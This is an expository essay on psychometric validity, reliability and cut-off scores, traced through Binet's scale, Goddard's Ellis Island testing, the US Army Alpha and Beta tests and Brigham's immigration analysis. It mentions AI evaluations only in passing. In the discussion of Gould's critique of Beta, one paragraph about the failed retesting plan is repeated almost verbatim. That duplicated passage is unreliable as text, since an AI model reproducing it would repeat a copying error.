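# Disputes over what tests measure when tests drive policy, from intelligence tests to AI evaluations

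## What a test score means and what a cut-off does with it

A psychological test sets people the same tasks under the same conditions and turns their answers into a number. The best-known kind is the intelligence test, whose modern form dates from 1905. Over the following century, governments used intelligence tests to argue about immigration, select soldiers and sort schoolchildren, while psychologists continued to disagree about what the scores meant. Companies and governments now also test what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, and the results can determine which safeguards apply to a system and, in some cases, whether its developer may release it.

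The disputes in both fields turn on a small set of ideas from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement.

### From answers to a score

The Wechsler scales, a widely used family of intelligence tests, are scored in the usual way. In Lanza's description of the fourth edition of the children's version, the examiner often gives each item between zero and two points and adds these up into a raw score for each subtest. A raw score of 31 means nothing by itself, so the examiner converts each raw score into a scaled score, which shows how the child compares with others of the same age, and combines the scaled scores into an IQ. The publisher sets the IQ scale so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, is 15.

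Norming gives a raw score its meaning by comparing it with the scores of a reference group or an older test. Suppose the reference group averages 40 raw points with an SD of 10. A child with 30 points is one SD below average and gets an IQ of 85. If the publisher had recruited a group that averaged 35 with the same SD, the same 30 points would have given the child an IQ of 92 or 93. Testing the child again would not reveal an error caused by an unrepresentative reference group, because the second score would contain the same error.

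A construct is the attribute that testers want to measure, such as intelligence or anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". The attribute is "postulated" because the examiner sees only the answers and has to infer it from them.

Reliability is the consistency of scores when the same person takes the test again. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of the scores. A test can be very reliable but have little validity. For example, people who take an intelligence test in a language they can't read will get low scores every time, but those scores don't measure their intelligence.

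### Four claims behind a rule

A cut-off is the score at which a rule treats test takers differently. Take a school that admits pupils to an advanced mathematics course if they score at least 60 on a test. Whoever wrote that rule is relying on four claims:

1. The score is accurate. A pupil would get about the same result on another day, or with another set of questions.
2. The score reflects the named attribute. Pupils differ in their scores because they differ in mathematical skill, and not because some of them read faster.
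3. The attribute predicts the outcome the policy cares about. Pupils with more of this skill do better in the advanced course.
4. Acting at this cut-off does more good than harm. Pupils are better off on the whole than they would be with a cut-off of 50 or 70, or with no test.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Scores that partly reflect which families pay for tutors are a poor measure of the pupils' own skill, but they may still predict success in the course, since the tutoring will probably continue. The pupils who would get the best marks in the advanced course may not be the ones who would gain most from taking it, so a school that predicted marks perfectly could still admit pupils who would gain less than some of those it turned away.

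The profession's guidance uses nearly the same example. *Validity*, the opening chapter of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, co-published by the American Educational Research Association, lists six propositions that a school might need to support before using a mathematics test for placement. Three of these are that scores generalize to other relevant sets of questions, that writing ability does not unduly influence them, and that high scorers do better in the course. Strong evidence for one proposition does not reduce the need for evidence on the others. None of the six is about whether the placement rule benefits anyone. The chapter treats costs and benefits as a further consideration for whoever decides to use the test.

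### What psychologists have meant by validity

Early testers considered a test valid to the extent that its scores correlated with an outside criterion, such as school marks or a supervisor's ratings. This definition still works well when the only goal is prediction. An employer who wants to know which applicants will perform well needs a test that correlates with performance, and may not care what else the test measures.

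The definition fails when the criterion is no better than the test. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of the first successful intelligence scale, developed by the French psychologist Alfred Binet. Psychologists valued it at first because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements. Fifty years later, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists believed the score and looked for what had misled the teachers. Similarly, people first had reason to trust the thermometer because it roughly matched their sense of hot and cold, and they now trust it over that sense.

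For cases where no single criterion can settle what a test measures, Cronbach and Meehl proposed checking a network of predictions. In their made-up example, scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 a perfect one.) That figure is enough to support using X to predict sweating. But the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X may instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat when they fail. The investigator then finds that X also correlates with friends' ratings of tenseness and with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern would be expected if X measured proneness to anxiety, but not if it measured ambition.

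They concluded that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences", so evidence for one use of a score does not automatically support another. They also held that until the evidence is in, a user has no justification for basing "terminal decisions" on the test.

In 1989 Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the American testing organisation Educational Testing Service, extended this account. He treated validity as a single judgement about how well evidence and theory support both the inferences and the actions that people base on scores. He also named two main ways a score can go wrong.

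Construct under-representation occurs when a test leaves out part of what it is supposed to measure. *Validity* gives the example of a children's reading test that omits a common type of reading material. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something the test is not supposed to measure, as when a mathematics test demands so much reading that pupils still learning English lose marks for their English. It can also raise scores. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), a study of tests of how well people work with an AI assistant, points out that a candidate who pastes in the question and copies out the reply may score as well as a skilled user.

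Messick also treated the social consequences of testing as part of validity, which remains the most contested part of his account. If a test harms some group because of one of these two flaws, the harm is evidence against the interpretation of the scores. If the scores mean what they should and the harm still occurs, it bears on whether to use the test for that purpose.

Messick's framework was hard to apply. The measurement theorist Michael Kane offered a more practical version, in which the tester writes out the reasoning from answers to decision and then checks each step. Peh and colleagues summarise the steps as scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. In the mathematics example, the tester gives a pupil's answers 62 points, infers that she would do about as well on other questions of the same kind, infers that she also has the skill in class, and concludes that she should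 take the advanced course. A critic can then say which step fails, which is more useful than calling the test invalid.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) rejected this direction in *The concept of validity*, arguing that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. On this view validity is a property of the test, and how people use the scores is a separate matter. "This test measures intelligence" and "there is no such thing as intelligence" cannot both be true, yet a definition of validity that requires only the right pattern of correlations allows both. The causal requirement also has some practical value. Five tests that all depend on fluent English will correlate with one another, and nobody could tell from the correlations alone that English is part of the reason.

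The disagreement continues. Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking psychological measurement*, kept the causal definition but distinguished a test's potential validity from the validity of its scores on a particular occasion. Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, complained that psychologists use one word for two incompatible concerns, the meaning of scores and the justification for using them. The professional standards agree with Messick and Kane, and *Validity* calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect.

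For someone judging a policy, much of this dispute is over what the word "validity" should mean. Borsboom's definition covers only the claim that a score reflects the named attribute, while Messick's and Kane's also cover the prediction and the decision based on the score. Neither camp holds that a good measure is enough to justify a rule.

### How precise one score is

Classical test theory, the oldest mathematical account of test scores, treats an observed score as the sum of a true score and an error. The true score is the average a person would get over many testings with the same procedure, so if the test has a built-in flaw, the true score includes its effect. Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variance (the square of the SD) in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores.

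From the reliability a tester can calculate the standard error of measurement (SEM), the typical distance between an observed score and the true score:

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

With a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.95, the standard error of measurement (SEM) is 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 points. A 95% band extends 1.96 SEMs, or about 6.6 points, either way, so for an observed IQ of 73 it runs from roughly 66 to 80. *Standard Error of Measurement* (Harvill, 1991), a teaching module for testers, stresses using the SEM to interpret single scores, score bands and differences between scores.

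That matters because 70 is a common cut-off. The US National Academies found broad consensus that a diagnosis of intellectual disability requires a score of about 70, two SDs below the mean, and noted that some diagnostic systems allow one SEM of flexibility around it. The band around 73 extends below 70, and American courts have had to deal with this problem in death-penalty cases.

In the general population, a person who scores 73 is more likely to belong above the cut-off of 70 than below it. Many more people have true scores in the upper 70s than in the upper 60s, so a 73 is more often a true 75 that came out slightly low than a true 69 that came out high. If true scores and errors both follow the bell curve, the chance that someone with a 73 has a true score of 70 or less is about 9%. The chance would be higher among people whom a doctor has already referred for suspected disability,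 because low true scores are more common in that group.

The SEM is calculated from the test's reliability, so its accuracy depends on how well reliability is estimated. Publishers can estimate reliability from a single sitting, by comparing one half of the test with the other (the split-half method), or by testing people twice. Whitaker (2008) noted that when people took Wechsler tests about a month apart, the reliabilities were 0.89 for a children's version and 0.91 for an adult one, which give larger SEMs than the split-half method does. A reliability of 0.89 gives an SEM of 5 points, so the band around 73 runs from about 63 to 83. Precision also varies along the scale. *Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms* (2014) reports that IQ tests have limited range and precision among people with intellectual disability, especially the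 more impaired. Using one SEM for everybody may therefore understate the error for the people the cut-off affects most.

### Where to put the cut-off

Misclassification means placing someone on the wrong side of a cut-off. It can happen in either direction, and moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

An example shows how steep the trade-off can be. Suppose 100,000 people take the test, their true scores and errors follow the bell curve, and the SEM is 3.4 for everyone. A law promises support to everyone with a true score of 70 or below, about 2,000 people. Officials see only the observed scores, so they give support to anyone whose observed score is at or below the cut-off.

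| Cut-off | People who get support | Entitled people the rule misses | People it supports by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 980 | 1,070 | 40 |
| 70 | 2,280 | 340 | 600 |
| 75 | 4,780 | 30 | 2,800 |

With a cut-off of 75, almost everyone entitled to support gets it, but more than half of those who get it are not entitled to it. With a cut-off of 65, nearly everyone who gets support is entitled to it, but half of those entitled go without. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A more reliable test would reduce both, as might a second source of evidence, such as an assessment of how a person copes with daily life.

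The best of the three cut-offs depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If both kinds are equally bad, 70 is best, with about 940 errors in all. If missing an entitled person is ten times as bad as supporting someone by mistake, 75 is better than 70. The test data can't establish how much worse one mistake is than the other, so someone has to decide. An official who adopts 70 because it is customary has made that decision without saying so.

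The table also uses the true score as the standard of correctness. A woman who sat the test in a language she barely reads might average 65 over any number of sittings. Her true score on that test is 65, and the table counts her as correctly classified.

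## The first mass tests, at Ellis Island and in the US Army, 1905 to 1919

### The Binet-Simon scale

In 1904 the French minister of public instruction appointed Alfred Binet to a commission on Paris schoolchildren who could not keep up with their classes. The commission favoured special education for these children and needed a way to identify them. Binet and a young physician, Théodore Simon, assembled thirty short tasks in rough order of difficulty (Minton, 1998). They tried tasks on children aged two to twelve from schools, hospitals, orphanages and asylums, and kept the tasks that best separated children who seemed normal from those who seemed retarded. The tasks ranged in difficulty from following a lighted match with the eyes to explaining the difference between abstract words such as "boredom" and "weariness".

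The scale had a narrow purpose. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, which he wrote with Simon, Binet (1905) told examiners to establish the child's present condition "and that only". They were to leave open whether the backwardness was inborn or acquired, and whether it was curable. He added that the scale did not, strictly speaking, measure intelligence, because intellectual qualities do not add up as lengths do. It ranked children, which he thought was enough for practical purposes. He wanted the examiner to see each child in a quiet room, with someone the child knew sitting by, and he warned that beginners would write down the bare results and miss the small observations that gave the results their meaning. He also warned that parents who wanted free board and lodging for a child in an institution might teach the child to fail.

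In their 1905 paper, Binet and Simon wrote that they were seeking "natural intelligence", separate from instruction, and they believed they had isolated it by giving the child nothing to read or write. This doesn't fit well with popular accounts, which often contrast Binet with later testers who believed in innate ability. Binet did reject the idea that a person's level could never rise. In a 1909 book, he called that idea a "brutal pessimism" (in the translation that Today in Science History prints) and promised to show that it had no foundation.

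In 1908 Binet and Simon rearranged the tasks by age. They placed a task at the six-year level if at least 75% of six-year-olds passed it, and a child who performed like an average eight-year-old had a "mental level" of eight. American translators rendered this as "mental age", which, in Minton's view, implied an orderly developmental progression that Binet had not intended.

### Goddard's study of immigrants

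Henry Goddard, who made the first American translation of Binet's scale in 1908, was director of research at the Training School in Vineland, New Jersey, an institution for people with intellectual disabilities. He applied the scale to adults and coined the word "moron" for the mildest grade of "feeble-mindedness", which covered adults with a mental age of no more than about twelve. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Psychologists Go to War*, he and Lewis Terman, who produced the standard American revision of the scale in 1916, also treated the scores as measures of genetically determined intelligence. Goddard's labels described a permanent condition, whereas a Paris school could use Binet's scale to decide which children to help that year.

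US law barred immigrants with defective intelligence, and doctors at Ellis Island, the immigration station in New York harbour, had to find them among thousands of arrivals. In 1913 Goddard's staff spent two and a half months there giving the Binet-Simon scale and other tests, mostly through interpreters. He published the results in 1917 and described his subjects as six small and highly selected groups, four of immigrants who seemed average and two of immigrants who seemed defective. *Two Immigrants Out Of Five Feebleminded* (1917), a summary in the magazine The Survey from the same month, lists the four average groups as 35 Jews, 22 Hungarians, 50 Italians and 45 Russians, including eight children whom Goddard left out of the analysis. For the selection, government doctors first took out everyone they could recognise as defective, and the Vineland psychologists then took out the obviously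 intelligent.

In one group of 30 adults, three tested as normal, two as borderline and 25, or 83%, as feeble-minded. The Survey calls these people Russians, but 30 is the number of Jewish adults left after five children are excluded, and later accounts give 83% as the Jewish figure. The other groups had similar results. A caption in a psychology textbook, Macmillan's *Testing Immigrants at Ellis Island*, gives 80% for "the Hungarians", 79% for "the Italians" and 87% for "the Russians", which wrongly suggests that Goddard sampled whole nationalities.

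Goddard found the figures hard to believe. He built a second scale from only those questions that 75% of the immigrants had passed, and the share classed as feeble-minded fell by about half, to roughly 40%. He then worried that this standard was too low for future American citizens. In one of the questions he had dropped, immigrants had to define common objects. Sixty per cent defined them only by their use, saying, for example, that a table is something to eat on or a horse is to ride. Goddard wrote that this "cannot but give us something of a shock".

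An examiner can treat the answer "to ride" as a sign of mental defect only if he knows how healthy adults with the same schooling, speaking through an interpreter, usually answer. Binet's norms came from French children, so they didn't provide this information. When Goddard applied a different norm to the same immigrants, half of the apparent feeble-mindedness disappeared. Binet had made a similar point in 1909. He wrote that if doctors defined normal hearing as the ability to hear a whisper at 100 metres, all of humanity would count as deaf. He thought they should draw the line where poor hearing begins to cause trouble in a person's life.

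Goddard had almost no evidence of that kind. Two years after the tests, his staff looked for fifty of the immigrants. They found two and had news of three more, and these were apparently doing well. Goddard argued that so few cases could not overturn his criterion. That is fair, but he still had no evidence from the immigrants' lives to support it.

He was more careful about some of his conclusions than his later reputation suggests. He denied that he was estimating the percentage of feeble-minded people among immigrants in general, although he immediately weakened this by adding that the obviously intelligent were so few that including them would lower his figures only a little. He leaned towards environment as the cause of the low scores, even though *The Kallikak Family*, his best-selling book of 1912, had argued that feeble-mindedness ran in families. The immigrants had grown up in poor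 surroundings, which seemed to him enough to explain the results. He also argued that if their condition were hereditary, twenty years of similar arrivals should have noticeably increased the number of feeble-minded people of foreign descent in the country, and they had not.

### How the port doctors tested

The doctors who did the official screening used a different method, which Mullan (1917), a surgeon in the US Public Health Service, described in *Mental Examination of Immigrants*. Everyone who had travelled outside the cabin classes walked past two doctors, who questioned at least half of them, usually by asking for a sum. The doctors chose the sum to suit the person, so they might ask a northern Italian girl who seemed to have some schooling to add 14 and 15, an illiterate man from southern Italy to add 8 and 9, and a Greek woman to add 6 and 6. Mullan argued that illiteracy, inexperience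 and the emotion of landing made sums harder for some people than for others, so the doctors needed different sums to bring out the same mental process.

Doctors chalked the coats of about nine immigrants in a hundred to mark them as possible mental cases, and sent them to a second room. There the immigrants counted, added and took the cube test, in which the examiner taps a row of blocks in some order and the subject copies him. Howard Knox, one of the Ellis Island doctors, had devised it for people who shared no language with the examiner. The doctors kept one or two of every nine for a thorough examination, which took between a day and a week.

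Lawrence Kolb, another surgeon in the service, later explained the objection to the ordinary tests, which psychologists had standardised on Americans whose language and surroundings differed from the immigrants'. When he tested visa applicants in Naples between 1929 and 1931, he used only tasks that did not require a sentence in reply. Schooling still seemed to matter, because literate adults did better than illiterate ones on a puzzle of fitting blocks into a board. Illiterate mothers did about as well on it as children of eight or nine, and Goddard's rule would have classified many of those women as feeble-minded. Kolb concluded that the scores could not establish differences in native ability between his groups.

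The doctors' approach was also flawed, because it relied on the examiner's impressions, with no fixed scoring on the inspection line, and on a good deal of national stereotype. Mullan wrote that a doctor would suspect an Englishman of being unbalanced if he answered questions like an Irishman. One doctor held a man as insane because he loved America and wanted to join its army, which the doctor recorded as "delusions of patriotism". Adjusting the questions to the group protected people from a test that assumed schooling, but two people could then face different standards because of a doctor's guess about where they came from.

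Neither of Goddard's percentages became policy. According to *US Faces Great Eugenic Problem* (1917), an article in the *Journal of Heredity*, officials turned away 1,247 people as mentally defective in 1914. Around 1.2 million immigrants arrived that year, so this was about one in a thousand. Goddard's work may still have had some effect. *The Survey* reported that deportations for feeble-mindedness rose by about 350% in 1913 and 570% in 1914 over the five preceding years, and partly credited his experiment with impressing the problem on the government doctors. It is hard to tell how much his experiment contributed, since the doctors were developing their own tests in the same years. The percentage of "defectives" found also depended on how much time examiners had for each person, and it rose when the war reduced the number of arrivals.

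### The Army's Alpha and Beta

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, Robert Yerkes, a Harvard animal psychologist and president of the American Psychological Association, organised a committee to test recruits. The committee, which included Goddard and Terman, first wanted to find and remove the mentally incompetent. By 1918 Yerkes was also recommending the tests for balancing the mental strength of units, helping personnel officers classify men, and picking out candidates for officer training, though each use needed its own evidence.

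Examining recruits one by one would have taken too long, so the committee wrote tests for large groups. Literate men took Army Alpha. Official ASVAB's *Army Alpha*, from a site about the military's current entrance test, gives sample questions. One is to continue the series 18, 14, 17, 13, 16, 12 (with 15 and 11), and one is to complete "shoe is to foot as hat is to" with kitten, head, knife or penny. Another is whether denim is a dance, a food, a fabric or a drink, which a clever man could only guess if he had never come across the word.

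Army Beta was for men who could not read English or did not speak it well. Warne, Burton and colleagues (2019), who went through the psychologists' 890-page official report for *Stephen Jay Gould's Analysis of the Army Beta Test in The Mismeasure of Man*, give the number who took it between April 1918 and January 1919 as 483,469. It had seven parts:

| Part | Task |
|---|---|
| Maze | Trace a path through five mazes |
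| Cube Analysis | Count the cubes in 16 drawings, including hidden ones |
| X-O Series | Continue 12 patterns of Xs and Os, in 1 minute 45 seconds |
| Digit Symbol | Use a key to write 90 symbols under digits, in 2 minutes |
| Number Checking | Say whether the two numbers in each of 50 pairs differ, in 3 minutes |
| Picture Completion | Draw the missing part of 20 pictures, in 3 minutes |
| Geometric Completion | Show how two or three shapes fit together into a square |

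Examiners explained the tasks mostly in mime. In the picture task, according to Gould's account in New Learning Online's *Yerkes' Army Intelligence Tests*, the examiner pointed to a drawing of a hand with a missing finger and told an assistant to "fix it", and the assistant drew the finger. Orderlies then walked round the room, pointed at the papers of men who were doing nothing and repeated the order.

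Each camp had its own way of deciding which of the two tests a man took. Usually the staff asked whether he could read a newspaper and write a letter home, and some camps also required a certain number of years at school. To correct sorting mistakes, the plan was for men who did very badly on Alpha to take Beta, and for men who failed Beta to see a psychologist individually, usually for some version of the Binet scale. About 30% of the men the Army tested in 1918 took Beta, and about a fifth of those had also taken Alpha. Examiners converted the total points on each test, up to 118 on Beta, into a letter grade from A to D−.

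### What the Army did with the grades

By the end of the war the psychologists had tested close to two million soldiers. The grades went to commanding officers, who used them as they liked. Some ignored them, and others spread high and low scorers evenly across their units.

Warne and colleagues report that the Army discharged 0.50% of all the men it tested, following individual testing. It sent another 0.64% to service organisations, which mainly did manual labour, and 0.61% to development battalions, which tried to make men with moderate mental or physical deficiencies fit for ordinary duty. Together these groups made up less than 2% of the men tested. Behavioral Scientist gives similar totals, with psychologists recommending about 8,000 men for discharge and the Army sending 19,000 to labour and noncombat units. Nobody lost his place in the Army because of a test score alone, and for most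 men the score made little or no difference, though a low one could block a promotion.

Officers disagreed about whether the grades were useful. The official report prints the opinions of fourteen officers at Camp Hancock in Georgia, only one unfavourable, and the commanders of the training camps all said that the results helped them. Yerkes, who edited the report, had some reason to show the programme at its best, but the report also describes indifferent or hostile commanders. The Army ended the testing soon after the war. It thought more of a separate committee under the psychologist Walter Dill Scott, which had made rating scales for choosing officers, and gave Scott the Distinguished Service Medal.

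### Gould's case against Beta

The best-known attack on the Army tests is in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. He argued that Beta's content was culturally biased, that the men took it in chaotic conditions with too little time, and that it was "ludicrous" to believe that it measured anything deserving the name of intelligence. Warne and colleagues answered him point by point and repeated one of his experiments with students. They acknowledged disliking his book. After collecting the data but before analysing them, they publicly registered their planned analyses to limit their freedom to pick convenient results.

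Gould ridiculed the picture test for expecting illiterate men and recent immigrants to notice a missing tennis net, a missing bowling ball or the missing horn of a phonograph. Warne and colleagues reply that he never explained why such items would be hard, and that many illiterate Americans were country people who knew that a pig has a tail. They also correct his account of who took the test, estimating that 60–65% of the men who took Beta were not immigrants and that only 10–12% had been in the country for less than five years. The pig example is a good reply to part of Gould's objection, but it doesn't show that the men were familiar with tennis nets. Settling the matter would require comparing how often immigrants and native-born men with the same total score got the tennis item right. Neither side's argument rests on such a comparison.

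The closest thing to it is a comparison of total scores among men with the same schooling. Among white draftees with an eighth-grade education, the native-born had a median Beta score only 1.9 points higher than the foreign-born. Among those with a fourth-grade education, the foreign-born did slightly better. If a large share of immigrants had failed to understand the test, the gap should have been larger. A few bad items could still have lowered each man's score by a point or two.

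Gould described the testing rooms accurately. The Army tested men in mess halls, storage buildings and hospitals, and some of them sat on the floor. But he misidentified one of his main witnesses. He attributed a complaint that men at the back of a crowded room at Camp Hancock could not hear the instructions to the camp's chief tester, when it came from an ordinary commanding officer, the one critic among the fourteen. Gould also wrote that most of the men must have been confused or terrified, with little evidence beyond his own reading of the instructions. Four decades later, one examiner recalled "the intense effort" of men who had never held a pencil. Warne and colleagues point out that this describes effort, not terror. But the recollection is evidence of construct-irrelevant variance, because Beta required fast work with a pencil and a man who had never used one would lose points whatever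 his intelligence. Warne and colleagues do not show in their reply how large this effect was.

The plan for retesting also broke down. The camps lacked staff and space, so some men who scored low on Alpha never took Beta, and many who failed Beta never saw a psychologist. This was more serious than Warne and colleagues suggest when they mention it as an understandable shortcoming of a hurried programme, because the later examinations were the main protection for men whom the group tests had misjudged. It also affects the averages, which include low Alpha scores from men who should have been retested on Beta.

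The failure is serious because those later examinations were the main protection for men whom the group tests had misjudged. It also affects the averages, which include low Alpha scores from men who should have been retested on Beta.

Gould based his complaint about time limits on 53 of his Harvard students, most of whom could not finish three of the seven parts. That doesn't prove the test was bad, since testers may set more items than anyone can finish in order to spread out the scores. The Army psychologists had tried longer limits on hundreds of men and shortened them because the test was too easy, so that literate men did better on Beta than on Alpha. Warne and colleagues add that later research linked mental speed to intelligence, so the short limits may have improved the test. That may be true for people equally used to paper and pencil, but a tighter limit would further lower the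 scores of people unfamiliar with them.

Gould also claimed that "vast numbers" of men scored zero, and he took this as proof that they had not understood what to do. The official report doesn't support his claim about the zeros. Only 4.0% of examinees scored below 10 points in total, and 2.6% scored below 5. On single parts, the share of zeros ranged from about 0.6% for Picture Completion to 9.7% for Geometric Completion. However, these single-part figures come from men literate enough to take Alpha, and the rates among ordinary Beta men may well have been higher. The psychologists dropped some trial parts that produced too many zeros, and they acknowledged that a zero alone could not show whether a man had very low ability or had misunderstood.

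### Whether Beta measured anything

The best evidence for Beta is that its scores agreed with other measures. They correlated 0.81 with Alpha and 0.73 with the Stanford-Binet, Terman's individual test, and they rose with years of schooling, army rank and officers' ratings of how well men did their jobs. If bewildered men had marked answers at random, their scores would not show this pattern, which Gould did not discuss.

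The correlations are less informative about the men Gould was most worried about. A correlation with Alpha includes only men who took both tests, and a man who could not read English could show little of his ability on Alpha. The scores may also correlate partly because schooling raises both. Within groups of similar background, the median correlation with years of education was 0.65 for Alpha and 0.55 for Beta.

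For their replication, Warne and colleagues gave Beta to introductory psychology students at a university in Utah that admits nearly everyone who applies, and analysed the 205 who finished every part. They made four predictions:

- **The students would score at least as well as Gould's.** They did not. At Harvard 58% had earned an A, while the average in Utah was 88.7 points, equivalent to a C+. Warne and colleagues put this down to Harvard's much more selective admissions.
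- **Similar shares of both groups would finish each part.** The shares differed significantly on five of the seven parts, in both directions. Warne and colleagues nevertheless count the prediction as supported, and conclude that Gould had probably given the test honestly.
- **Scores on the parts would correlate positively with one another and with outside measures.** Most did. Total scores correlated 0.38 with the students' self-reported results on the ACT, a college admissions test, but only 0.14 with their self-reported college grades.
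- **A model with one general ability would fit better than a model with a separate ability for the parts that use written numbers.** The two fitted equally well, in the new data and in two sets of wartime data, and Warne and colleagues preferred the simpler one. In the wartime data the two supposed abilities correlated 0.975, so there is little sign that written numbers were a special obstacle.

The reliability of the students' total scores was only 0.49. With their standard deviation of about 10 points, that gives a standard error of measurement of about 7, so a 95% band around one student's score would be about 28 points wide. The Army's scores were probably more reliable, because reliability tends to be lower in a group whose members are alike, and college students are more alike than draftees. Beta's correlation of 0.81 with Alpha also implies that its reliability among the men who took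 both tests was at least 0.66 (0.81 squared), if errors on the two tests were independent.

The replication is good evidence that scores on Beta's tasks correlate with one another and are related to academic ability. It can't show how the test worked for an illiterate farmhand in 1918, because all the students could read and write and knew how to take a test. The wartime evidence contradicts Gould's claim that Beta measured nothing worth calling intelligence. His doubts about the use of pencils, unfamiliar objects and crowded rooms are still reasons to distrust some individual scores and small differences between groups.

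### Whether it measured inborn ability

A test can usefully rank men by what they can do now while showing little about what they were born with. The ranking is enough for an officer choosing a clerk, but predicting how a man's children will do requires knowing why he scored as he did.

The Army psychologists were not consistent about which of these they had measured. The official report uses the phrase "innate intelligence" only twice, neither time to claim that the tests measured it. In a shorter book, Yerkes and Clarence Yoakum claim three times that the tests did measure it. Warne and colleagues see this as a sign that the texts had several authors who disagreed, and they are probably right that Gould made the group sound more certain than it was. The data gave the psychologists good reason for caution, because better-schooled groups scored higher, which could mean that school raises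 scores, that able children stay in school longer, or both. The report leaned towards the view that native intelligence was an important reason for staying in school, but a correlation could not show how important it was.

Immigrants' scores raised the same difficulty. Those who had lived in the United States longer scored higher, perhaps because they had learned English and grown used to American ways, or perhaps because the less successful had gone home. Yerkes left the question open and called for more research. In the 1920s, Carl Brigham, who had helped to develop Alpha, used the same scores to argue that newer immigrants were less intelligent. To separate these explanations, the Army would have had to test the same men soon after they arrived and again years later, but it tested them only during the war.

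## The Army scores in the American immigration debate, 1921 to 1930

Carl Brigham, who now taught psychology at Princeton, took up Yerkes's open question of why immigrants who had lived longer in the United States scored higher. In *A Study of American Intelligence*, Brigham (1922) reanalysed the Army psychologists' published scores and treated them as a mental census of the country. Charles W. Gould (not the later critic Stephen Jay Gould), who had written a book in favour of "pure-bred races", suggested and sponsored the study. Yerkes wrote the foreword, commending the book to lawmakers and telling them that Brigham presented facts.

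### Scores and years of residence

Army psychologists had converted results from Alpha, Beta and the individual examinations to a single "combined scale" so that men who had taken different tests could be compared. On this scale, 81,465 native-born white men averaged 13.77, with a standard deviation of 2.86, and 12,492 foreign-born white men averaged 12.05. Brigham then divided the immigrants who had reported their length of residence into five groups.

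| Years in the US | Men | Average score | Share taking Alpha | Average from Alpha | Average from Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 3,576 | 11.41 | 19% | 13.46 | 11.11 |
| 6 to 10 | 4,287 | 11.74 | 26% | 13.57 | 11.29 |
| 11 to 15 | 1,897 | 12.47 | 41% | 13.91 | 11.62 |
| 16 to 20 | 771 | 13.55 | 66% | 14.31 | 12.22 |
| Over 20 | 764 | 13.82 | 73% | 14.56 | 11.93 |

The newest arrivals scored 2.36 points below the native-born average, and the men who had been in the country longest matched it. The samples are too large for chance to explain the trend, but their size doesn't show what caused it.

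The Army psychologists had considered two explanations, that immigrants adapted to American life and that the less able ones left, but there were two others. The scale may have been at fault, since most newcomers took Beta and most long-settled men took Alpha. Or each wave of arrivals may have been less intelligent than the one before, in which case no individual's score need have risen. Brigham chose this last explanation, mainly by rejecting the others.

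Brigham's case against selective return is good. About one immigrant left for every three who arrived between 1908 and 1917, and he thought that successful people were as likely to go home as failures. Selective return is also too small an effect to explain the whole 2.41-point rise. If scores follow the bell curve, losing exactly the lowest-scoring third of the newest group would have raised its average by only about 1.6 points, and no real pattern of departures would be that selective.

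### Whether the scale was at fault

The share of men who took Alpha rose across the five groups, from 19% in the newest to 73% in the longest-settled, so any error in converting scores from one test to the other would have distorted the trend. If the conversion scored everyone who did not take Alpha one point too low, it would lower the newest group's average by 0.81 points, because 81% of them took some other test, and the longest-settled group's average by only 0.27. That would create 0.54 points of the 2.41-point rise. Creating the whole rise would take an error of about 4.5 points, or more than one and a half standard deviations.

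The Army psychologists knew of one large discrepancy between the tests. For 4,893 men who took both, the Alpha scores converted to an average of 10.78 and the Beta scores to 12.16. Many of these men had done badly on Alpha because their English was poor. Brigham used only their Beta scores, so the discrepancy did not affect their results. He also estimated that if a quarter of the newcomers with only an Alpha score should have taken Beta as well, correcting their scores would raise the newest group's average by about 0.06 points.

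A conversion error alone therefore cannot explain the trend. But Brigham also claimed to have demonstrated that the scale was accurate for immigrants, and his evidence doesn't support that. The psychologists had worked out the conversion from 1,047 men who were all born in English-speaking countries. Those men's results could show which Beta score usually went with which Alpha score among people who spoke the examiner's language, but not how many points a farmhand from Sicily lost on Beta because he had never taken a test. Brigham also found that immigrants who took Alpha had a spread of Alpha scores similar to that of the 1,047, but this comparison leaves out the 68% of newcomers who took Beta.

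### Why the rise on Beta does not rule out adaptation

Brigham's main argument against adaptation relied on Beta, which required no English. If language and schooling explained the trend, he reasoned, scores should rise on Alpha and stay level on Beta. He found nearly equal gains, 1.12 points on Alpha and 1.11 on Beta, and concluded that the groups differed in native intelligence.

The two gains are less alike than they appear. Brigham measured the Alpha gain up to the men with over 20 years' residence, but the Beta gain only up to the group with 16 to 20 years, where Beta scores peaked. Over the whole span, the Beta gain was 0.82 points.

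The gains within each test also make up less than half of the trend. If every group had taken the same mix of tests, these gains would have raised the average by 0.8 to 1.0 points, depending on which group's mix is used. The rest of the rise is associated with more of the long-settled men taking Alpha instead of Beta, since immigrants averaged over two points higher on Alpha. The camps sorted men mainly by whether they could read and write English, and many of the long-settled men had had twenty years to learn, so their taking Alpha more often does not necessarily mean they were abler.

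A person can adapt to American life in ways unrelated to English. Beta's mimed instructions, pencil work and pictures of American objects were probably easier for a man who had been to school or had lived in the country for years. Beta scores rose with schooling even among men of similar background, although Brigham wrote that Beta was not an educational measure in any sense.

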